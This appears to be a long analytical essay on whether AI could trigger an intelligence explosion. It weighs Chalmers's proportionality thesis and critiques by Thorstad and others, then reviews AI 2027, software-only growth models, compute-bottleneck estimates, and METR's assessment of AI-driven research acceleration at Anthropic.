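Suppose the best machine that people can design is 10 per cent more intelligent than they are. According to the thesis, this machine can design one 10 per cent better than the best that people could manage, which means 10 per cent better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each later machine. After 49 generations, the latest is more than a hundred times as intelligent as a person. The conclusion follows by mathematical induction. Chalmers pointed out that the thesis has to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred.

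The thesis corresponds to step 3 of the five-step argument, and the outcome is very different if it is false. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10 per cent gain leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, so the machines never get more than about 21 per cent beyond the people who started the process.

This result can follow from an ordinary assumption, such as that the difficulty of designing a mind increases with the square of its intelligence. A designer who is 10 per cent more able can then handle a design that is 10 per cent more difficult, but the resulting mind is only 4.9 per cent more intelligent than its designer. The next gain is 2.4 per cent, and the total gain again stops at 21 per cent. So the thesis requires that the difficulty of designing minds not grow faster than their designers' ability.

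Whether Chalmers's premise holds also depends on how people measure intelligence. If successive machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16 on one scale, the score doubles each time. On a logarithmic scale the same machines might score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the gains shrink from 100% to 50% to 33%. Chalmers acknowledged this and asked for a scale that agrees reasonably well with our intuitions. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, whose review of one of Chalmers's talks appeared on the website of the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers does define them in his paper, but only by comparison, and he leaves "intelligence" undefined.

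Chalmers also offered a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, that improves along with the first. If the two don't improve together, a machine might become extraordinarily good at writing programs that write programs but no better than a person at curing diseases. Chalmers considered it an open question how closely such abilities are linked.

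### Turing and the average human

Chalmers's positive case for the thesis takes up two sentences. He expected a 10 per cent increase in intelligence to lead to breakthroughs that would make the next increase significantly larger. He added that small differences in people's design ability seem to lead to large differences in what they design. He contrasted Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who designs "nothing of importance".

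Chalmers wrote that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the highest possible intelligence. Gradual improvement might get stuck, he argued, but a mind can change in an enormous number of directions, and a designer can also jump to a promising design some distance away. These points make it likely that more intelligent minds are possible, but they don't show how much a mind's ability to design others grows as it becomes more intelligent.

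The most detailed critique is *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2022). He objected that Turing is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Using him as an example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer. And Turing's machines didn't obviously have any design ability, so his case is not evidence about a second round, in which machines design their successors. Chalmers offered no other evidence about what happens above the human range, and it is hard to see what evidence he could have had.

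Twenty-six commentaries on Chalmers's paper appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. By his count, about four endorsed the singularity wholeheartedly and about seven rejected it. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) wrote that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentaries focused on the proportionality thesis, because the success of his argument might depend largely on it.

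The AI researcher Drew McDermott pointed out that a series of ever smaller increases in intelligence can approach a limit. Chalmers answered that, by definition, each machine in his series exceeds the last by at least a fixed amount. This answers the logical point, but a definition can't guarantee that anyone will be able to build the machines.

He also argued that even if minds can't become much cleverer, a being that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would still be far beyond us. To do that, it would have to think about 158 million times as fast as hundreds of physicists. It would also have to enrich uranium and produce plutonium, which took up most of the project's budget, and thinking faster wouldn't make those processes happen in a second.

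Chalmers reported a parody from a teacher who heard him speak at Berkeley. If people could train a superteacher, better at every kind of teaching than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects. Chalmers replied that the brain's limits may prevent a teacher who is 10 per cent better from producing pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that designing AI may be different. That may be so, but the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't justify the conclusion.

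### Thorstad's doubts about growth

In his 2022 working paper, Thorstad called the growth assumptions behind the singularity "scientifically implausible". In the *Philosophical Studies* version, he made the weaker charge that they were "undersupported". He was willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he denied that there is good reason to expect long, accelerating growth that leaves machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average person.

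Even ordinary exponential growth can be too slow for this. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and 20 years at one doubling every two years. Thorstad gave five reasons to doubt that growth would be faster than this and last long enough.

He began with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Growth through many orders of magnitude is unusual, so a few suggestive considerations shouldn't persuade anyone to expect it. The principle is sensible, but it sets a standard of proof and adds no evidence about AI. It also matters much less for a modest claim, such as that an AI will make itself three times as capable over several years and then stop, because that wouldn't require an extraordinary growth rate.

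Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Hanson had argued this in 1998, and Thorstad added figures from several fields. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. The capacity of computer chips doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity fell 18-fold, so maintaining that pace took a huge increase in researchers and money.

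New drugs and better wheat don't do research, so those examples can't show what would happen in a field whose products did. The chip example is closer, and less discouraging than it sounds. Those 43 years contain about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more research than the one before. If AIs did the research, and each chip doubling also doubled their output, that output would grow much faster than the difficulty. The doublings in the series from Yudkowsky's letter of March 2000 would then take 4.7 years in total instead of four.

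This calculation assumes that twice the computing power yields twice the research and that new factories appear instantly, and Thorstad disputes both assumptions for other reasons. But it shows that an explosion is possible even if ideas become harder to find. Thorstad acknowledges that Tom Davidson and David Roodman, who have modelled explosive growth, included declining research productivity in their models. He accepts that the decline may not be a severe problem for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. The decline makes a long explosion less likely, because even a small decline adds up over many rounds.

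Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks, which affect even a short explosion. As with the chip factory in Resch's example, work that an AI can't speed up limits the whole process. If such work takes a tenth of the time needed for each improvement, the process can become at most ten times as fast. For research to become a hundred times as fast, the slow part can take up no more than 1 per cent of the original time. His examples of slow work include mining materials, building factories and generating electricity. He argued that nobody should expect all of these to become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

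But a bottleneck of this kind slows progress without limiting how far it can go. Ten times the usual speed would still produce a decade of progress every year. A more intelligent system might also find a way to shorten the slow part. And Thorstad's general argument doesn't establish how large the slow part is, which is an empirical question.

Physical limits, by contrast, eventually stop growth altogether. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly makes chips overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad concluded that any route to better AI will sooner or later meet similar constraints. Hardly anyone who takes an intelligence explosion seriously denies this. Chalmers wrote that the laws of physics prevent the process from going on indefinitely, but thought human brains were unlikely to be anywhere near the limit.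 Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* also accepts that progress will level off, possibly long before it reaches those limits, and examines how much progress is possible before then. Even with a ceiling a thousand times above the human level, the outcomes people fear or hope for from the singularity would still be possible.

Thorstad's final reason is that performance improves more slowly than hardware does. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cited work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In all five, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance. If intelligence behaves the same way, its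 exponential growth would require hardware to grow much faster than exponentially.

This is his best evidence against the proportionality thesis, but some of it depends on the choice of scale. The Elo scale, used to rate chess and Go players, is logarithmic. A player with a 400-point advantage should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player with an 800-point advantage about a hundred. So when a rating rises linearly, this ratio grows exponentially. Thorstad invited his opponents to suggest measures of performance that grow exponentially, and this ratio is one. Nobody knows whether the ability to design AI behaves more like the rating or the ratio.

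The evidence is also about hardware, but an AI that discovered better algorithms could improve without new chips, as chess programs did between Deep Blue and Deep Rybka 3. Still, anyone who expects a thousandfold increase in computing power to produce a thousandfold increase in intelligence has to explain these results, even if the explosion would be short.

### Bostrom and Moore's law

Thorstad used the same data against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a formula for the speed of a takeoff. In this formula, the rate at which intelligence grows equals "optimization power" (the amount of skilled design effort) divided by "recalcitrance" (the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence).

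If an AI's effort grows in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also falls as intelligence rises, growth is much faster. In Bostrom's model of this case, intelligence increases a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. To justify the assumption that recalcitrance falls, he imagined a system that doubles in capacity every 18 months while people put a roughly constant effort into it, a pattern he thought was about in line with Moore's law and progress in software.

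Thorstad objected that the effort had not been constant. The research needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose 18-fold, so he concluded that recalcitrance had been rising. But Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit, not for a doubling. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971, for 18 times the effort, so the effort per extra transistor fell enormously. Accounting for the rise in effort therefore makes little difference to Bostrom's argument about hardware. Thorstad's other objection, that intelligence hasn't kept up with hardware, weakens the argument more.

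Some of Bostrom's other suggestions are weaker. He wrote that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence, and that an AI might start to improve quickly once its general reasoning became good enough. Thorstad replied that these suggestions restate the hope of an intelligence explosion without giving evidence for it.

One reply to doubts about growth doesn't need a proportionality thesis. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections and responses, quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who saw nothing special about AI because the world already has billions of general intelligences. The collection's response is that a digital mind would change the world even if it were no cleverer than a person, because it would be fast, it could copy itself, and its copies could easily share a goal. That may well be true, but it supports the claim that AGI would be important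 more than the claim that it would lead to an intelligence explosion.

### The complexity brake

An earlier objection concerned the discoveries people would have to make before any explosion could begin. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had popularised the idea of a singularity in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and had predicted one by 2045. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves challenged him in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (October 2011). They accepted that a singularity "might one day occur" but thought it was a very long way off.

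Allen and Greaves argued, according to the step-by-step reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Getting that software would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. They doubted that the necessary understanding would arrive by 2045, because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more.

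Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read his book and cited only an essay from 2001. He mainly argued that the brain's design can't be as complicated as the finished organ, because the design has to fit in the genome, which he calculated compresses to about 50 million bytes. He concluded that the brain must build most of its structure by repeating simple patterns. He also denied that software lags behind hardware, citing a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Better algorithms made the solution 43,000 times faster, while faster processors contributed a thousandfold improvement.

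The size of the genome is a good reason to think a mind doesn't need an impossibly long program. But a short description may still be very hard to find or understand. The rules of the Game of Life take two lines, and nobody can derive all its patterns from them. The planning problem shows how much algorithms can improve once people know what the problem is, but in 2011 they didn't know that for general intelligence.

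Kurzweil's view on whether AI requires neuroscience has held up better than Allen and Greaves's. Developers built large language models without a detailed understanding of the brain, and they don't fully understand the models either. This removes much of the reason to expect the complexity brake to delay AI, though it doesn't establish when AGI will arrive.

If the brake did apply, it might make the eventual explosion more sudden. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, and Carl Shulman argued this in a 2010 talk, which Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). They noted that computing hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. Progress may depend on rare insights and on experiments that have to be done in sequence. Ten thousand people working for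 one year probably can't match a thousand working for ten.

While researchers wait for those insights, computers keep getting better. If hardware doubles every two years and the software arrives 20 years after computers match the brain, the first human-level AI could immediately run about a thousand copies of itself. If the software arrives early, the AI will need the largest computer available, and the explosion can go only as fast as people build more hardware. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth. His conclusion depends on hardware improving throughout the delay, which Thorstad would dispute. If hardware does keep improving, doubting that human-level AI will arrive soon isn't by itself a reason to doubt that the explosion would be fast.

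### Sandberg's list

In January 2011 Sandberg asked the Extropy mailing list what would limit the speed at which intelligence can amplify itself. At a recent workshop he had been struck by how confident people were in their conflicting answers. He suggested seven possible bottlenecks:

- the rate of economic growth
- the availability of investment
- the time needed for experiments and other contact with the world
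- the complexity of the software
- the shortage of suitable hardware
- bandwidth, or how fast data can move
- delays caused by the speed of light

Sandberg offered these as questions. Two months later, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, tried to show that none of the issues he raised would prevent an explosion. They thought it highly probable that someone could build a human-level AGI, but they didn't argue for it. The explosion begins when an AGI that can understand its own design "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". It ends, for the purposes of their argument, at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. They would call it an explosion even if it took a century.

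They argued briefly that money would not be a limit, because once a human-level AGI existed, governments and companies would compete to invest in it, as the United States had invested in the Apollo programme. This is convincing, because an AGI that could do a scientist's job would be worth a great deal. They also argued that a shortage of supercomputers would slow the explosion only at first, until hardware became cheaper. Bandwidth and the speed of light leave electronic components plenty of room to go faster than neurons, which exchange signals about once a millisecond.

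They answered the software problem by arguing that an AGI could leave its software alone and run on faster hardware. A person who thought a thousand times as fast would do a thousand years of thinking in a year. But the comparison with neurons supports this argument only if the first AGI exchanges signals as slowly as a brain does. If it needs the fastest available chips to reach human level, it has already used up much of that advantage. The clock speeds of ordinary processors had also stopped rising quickly by the mid-2000s, and most later gains came from running more processors in parallel.

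The AGI would therefore have to develop new hardware, and Loosemore and Goertzel agreed that this would require experiments, some of them slow. But they argued that laboratories complain of a shortage of good scientists, not of slow experiments, and that it would be a strange coincidence if research had reached the limits of talent and of experimental speed at the same moment. This is a reasonable argument that more scientists would speed up research today, but it doesn't show how much further they could speed it up once talent is no longer scarce. If experiments that can't be shortened take up just 5 per cent of research time now, research could become at most 20 times as fast, well short of the hundredfold increase they had in mind.

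They seem to have recognised this gap. They wrote that an AGI a thousand times beyond the human level might do a thousand years of science in one year, provided experiments didn't become a significant limit. A reader in a LessWrong discussion asked why they were so sure that more time to think would greatly speed up discovery.

In a commentary printed with Loosemore and Goertzel's essay in a 2012 book, the futurist Peter Bishop questioned its starting point. He argued that an AGI might not understand its own design, just as people don't understand theirs. If it were a huge neural network, he said, perhaps neither it nor its makers would know how it reached its judgments. This objection has become more serious since developers began building the most capable AI systems as neural networks. A system that doesn't understand its own design might still help train a better one, but it wouldn't meet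 the condition that Loosemore and Goertzel called the one absolute prerequisite for an explosion.

Loosemore's part in the essay is compatible with his earlier position, which he spent a year defending on SL4, that nobody could design an AGI by reasoning from its parts. He had rejected step 1 of the five-step argument as others defended it, but he thought people could build an AGI by experiment, and he accepted the later steps. He could also rely on faster hardware without giving up his theory, because speeding up a working mind doesn't require anyone to predict what a redesigned one would do.

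Thorstad's position is almost the reverse. He granted human-level AI for the sake of argument but disputed the growth that is supposed to follow. Refuting Loosemore's objection therefore wouldn't answer Thorstad's, and a human-level AGI built by trial and error would be consistent with both.

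## AI 2027 and the attempt to measure the feedback loop

By 2025 AI systems could write useful programs, so forecasters could extrapolate from what those systems did. That April the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*. It describes, month by month, how automated programming might lead to automated AI research, and then to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median estimates were later.

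### From coding to superintelligence

AI 2027 follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, which builds AIs mainly to speed up its own research. It tracks the effect with a multiplier, the rate of algorithmic progress with AI's help divided by the rate without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in two weeks as it would in three weeks without AI. The multiplier excludes progress from buying more computers.

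| Date in the scenario | What the best AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Help programmers | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Do much of the programming | 3 |
| March 2027 | Program better than any person | 4 |
| September 2027 | Do AI research better than any person | 50 |

By March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its AI, which do as much programming as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Yet progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because programming is only one part of research. Someone still has to decide which experiments to run, and the experiments need computing power. Progress speeds up much more once the AI also becomes better than people at choosing and interpreting experiments. By September, OpenBrain makes about a year's algorithmic progress every week, and its main constraint is a shortage of computing power.

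AI 2027 dates the later stages by estimating how long people would need to reach each one without AI, then dividing by the multiplier. For example, its guess is that people would need about 19 years to get from an AI that outperforms the best researchers to one that is vastly better than them. At a multiplier of 25, those 19 years shrink to nine months, and at 250 to four weeks. Its range around the 19 years is very wide because nobody has done any of that work.

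*AI 2027* is a large advance on Yudkowsky's 1998 model, which had no numbers for its feedback loop. It starts from working systems, dates each stage and states how much each one speeds up research, so readers can compare its predictions with events. But only the early numbers come from measurements, and the jump to superintelligence depends on the later ones, which are the authors' judgments.

### Criticism, revision and a grade

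*AI 2027* based its date for the superhuman programmer partly on a trend published in March 2025 by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task the AI can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster recently. In one version of the forecast, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

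In June 2025 a critic who writes as titotal objected that such a curve reaches infinity within a fixed time, almost regardless of where it starts. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, any number of doublings fits into 45 months. An AI that starts with one-hour tasks reaches month-long tasks (167 working hours) after about 24 months, and one that starts with one-second tasks gets there after 39 months. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumed 10 per cent, and titotal found little in the data to support that figure.

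Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted several of titotal's criticisms and corrected the model. He and his colleagues still expected the doublings to speed up, because an AI that can complete a one-year project probably has most of the skills needed for a two-year one. This is a good reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't show how much.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected more broadly that powerful technologies take decades to change the world, because organisations have to learn to use them and testing them safely takes time. But the feedback loop in *AI 2027* runs inside one company, which can adopt its own AI immediately, so their objection applies more to what a superintelligence could do afterwards.

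In December 2025 the AI 2027 team published a new model that predicted fully automated programming several years later than their old one had. They now expected AI to speed up research less in the period before it could do all the programming. In April 2026, after a run of fast progress, they moved their estimates earlier again.

In February 2026 they also compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened, and estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. For example, AI 2027 predicted a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, but the best score at that time was about 75 per cent. Most of the predictions without numbers came true roughly on time.

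The scenario covers 32 months, from April 2025 to December 2027. At 65 per cent of its pace, the same events would take 49 months and end in May 2029. That would be a modest delay by the standards of earlier forecasts. But events in 2025 test only the opening of the scenario, before AI is supposed to speed up research very much, so a forecast can get those months nearly right and still be wrong about the feedback loop.

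### The simplest software-only model

Economists and forecasters have tried to isolate the feedback loop by asking what would happen if AI did all the research and the number of chips stayed the same. In the simplest model, the answer depends on one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run on the same chips.

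Each doubling of software then requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so the amount of new research needed also grows by that factor each time. But the AI research force has doubled. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the results are:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling | All doublings together |
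|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 months | 22 months | 29 months | no limit |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | no limit |
| 1.5 | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | 6 months | 58 months |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 4.8 months | 3 months | 32 months |

With r at 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last, and the times add up to about 58 months. The first five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, take 40 months, and the next five take about 12 and a half. With r at 0.7, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about diminishing returns, and researchers can try to measure those returns by estimating r, though the results so far are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu reviewed an earlier survey of such estimates and described its evidence as imperfect and mixed.

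The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- AI does all the research from the start, at least as well as people.
- Twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful research.
- r stays the same as software improves.
- Each improvement takes effect immediately, without months of training.
- Computing power for experiments doesn't limit progress.

The last assumption matters most. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes many chips. If a laboratory has a million researchers but can run only ten large experiments a month, most of them will be waiting, and the table doesn't apply, whatever the value of r.

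### Does computing power limit research?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer the title's question using data on AI companies' spending. They treated research as the product of two inputs, thinking and computing power, and asked how easily one can replace the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more thinking can make up for scarce computing power, for instance through better-designed small experiments. If it is below 1, whichever input is scarce eventually limits research.

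Suppose thinking and chips start out equally important, and a company gets a hundred times as much thinking with the same chips. With an elasticity of 2, its research effort grows about 30-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, its research effort doesn't quite double, and even unlimited thinking couldn't more than double it. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity below 1 rules out a software-only explosion unless improvements make further improvements so much easier that people alone could have caused one. They found that condition implausible.

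Their data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing power and researchers can easily replace each other, companies should have used far more computing power per employee as a result. With an elasticity of 2.58, for example, a company would use six times as much per employee whenever wages doubled relative to the price of computing.

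The baseline version, which counts raw computing power, gave that estimate. The other version counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model, and it gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

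The estimates differ because a unit of computing became cheaper, while the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment at their scale became more expensive, even compared with wages. By either measure, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. They seem to have been using it in place of people if what they were buying had become cheaper, but to have been unable to do without it if it had become more expensive.

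| Data or method | Elasticity, raw computing power | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but the baseline estimate in the last row falls below the threshold of 1. With a standard error of 0.10, the true value could also be slightly above 1. The optimistic estimate of 2.58 is therefore less secure than it appears.

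The pessimistic version has a different weakness. The companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they used for training. The exact fraction makes no difference to the estimates, but a change in it over time would. Assuming a constant fraction also means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that this version could be badly wrong if it did. Their paper shows that the answer depends on how large an experiment has to be to teach researchers something, which can't be inferred from spending data.

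AI researchers are also divided. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews. Fifteen researchers distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Some of them thought AI could already produce plenty of ideas but couldn't tell which ones were worth testing. That judgment becomes more valuable if computing power is scarce, because a bad choice wastes an experiment.

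Interviewees at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The people at the companies had seen recent progress firsthand, but several interviewees pointed out that such companies attract believers and have investors to impress. Only 25 of the 182 people whom Field and colleagues invited took part, so the proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Twenty of the 25, including some who doubted that growth would be explosive, counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

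### The time it takes to go round the loop

The simple model also assumes that improvements take effect immediately. With r at 1.5, the nineteenth doubling takes less than six days, but developers may need weeks or months to train a new model. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examined what happens when each cycle of the loop takes a certain amount of time, which he calls the generation time.

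Ord proved that ability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If every generation takes at least a week, at most 52 fit in a year, and each adds a finite amount. The generation times in Yudkowsky's letter of March 2000 do shrink fast enough, and the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had published a version of the same series in 1985. Ord thought it highly unlikely that anyone could shorten the generation time without limit.

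This result is less reassuring than it may sound. Suppose an AI starts with an ability of 1, every generation takes exactly a year, and each generation adds the square of the ability it starts with. Over five years, the ability grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. It never becomes infinite, but the worry about the feedback loop doesn't depend on that. Ord regards growth of this kind, faster than exponential but always finite, as the normal result of a strong feedback loop with a fixed generation time.

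The generation time does affect how much warning people would get. In this example they have a year to examine each new system, even the last, which is about 1,800 times as capable as its predecessor. If each generation took a week, they would have only that long.

Ord also pointed out that models like the one in the table describe an explosion in efficiency, in which the same chips run more and more copies of an AI. They don't measure how much more intelligent each copy becomes. He thought such models might understate what could happen, because an AI could also improve its intelligence. But the models don't provide a measured rate for the central idea in Good's argument, that a machine could design a more intelligent machine.

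### An estimate of the whole loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate how strong the loop is now. Progress sustains its own acceleration, in their definition, if it keeps getting faster while people, chips and other outside inputs stay the same. The test depends on the product of three numbers:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
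- how much AI's abilities improve when algorithms do
- how much research effort grows when AI's abilities improve

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research effort, which is the same as r, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. To measure AI's abilities, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index.

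The loop can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points double the productivity of research, which requires a gain of roughly 15 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues used the speed-ups that AI engineers report to estimate a gain of about 9 per cent a point since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that can write and test programs with little supervision. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms makes research only about one and a half times as productive, so each doubling would take about a third longer than the last if all outside inputs stayed the same. They concluded that the loop wasn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

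This is the most direct test so far of step 3 of the five-step argument, but the result depends on the figures used. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithms have been improving tenfold a year. Using tenfold instead of threefold raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent the paper estimated, so the same loop would be strong enough. The error could also go the other way. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs have been growing much faster than threefold, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

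Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and list the figures that companies would have to publish to improve it. Like Chalmers, they allow that a loop might accelerate only narrow abilities where a computer can check every result, such as making algorithms more efficient. In that case, step 5 would not follow.

### Code written and research sped up

The most impressive figures companies publish are about programming. Anthropic reported that the amount of code its engineers added per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But a laboratory that writes eight times as much code doesn't necessarily learn eight times as much. Some of the extra code may go into tools nobody would have bothered to write before, and every large experiment still needs computing time.

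Estimates from people who do the work address the question more directly but are hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI, and an Anthropic estimate of about four times for its Claude Mythos Preview model. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when allowed to use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the trial is weak evidence about current tools, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

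OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), measured how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent that involved launching them, and 25 per cent that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

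OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount, which suggests that a team of 60 with agents would do as well as a team of 100 without them. If a team's output were proportional to its size, agents would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is far below many self-reports. The estimate may be too high or too low, because the answers were hypothetical and the least productive 40 per cent of a team may do much less than 40 per cent of its work.

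AI also performs unevenly in tests on separate research problems. According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies' own reports show models beating people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimization problem, but often failing at complex debugging. One study they cite found that AI systems doing research had weaknesses both in choosing what to investigate and in carrying out the work. These tests measure parts of the feedback loop, but not how much faster a company produces better models. Measuring that requires looking inside a company.

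### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger precautions once AI "dramatically" speeds up the company's progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic defines this as progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. It then gave METR 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff to examine the claim.

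METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November and reached a different conclusion about the pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main estimate: since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores included three unreleased models. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's wider range for the true speed-up, 1.3 to 3, and its best guess that about 80 per cent of it came from AI. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

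METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause. A hiring spree or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but, according to 80,000 Hours, couldn't explain why it had lasted so long. Ruling out these explanations makes AI a plausible cause, but the figure of 80 per cent depends heavily on evidence that outsiders can't see. METR wrote that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

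Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also describes two doubts that METR raised about the measurement itself. The acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper. The estimate is still better evidence than a company's count of its own code, because METR does not accept payment for its work and Anthropic let METR draw its own conclusions.

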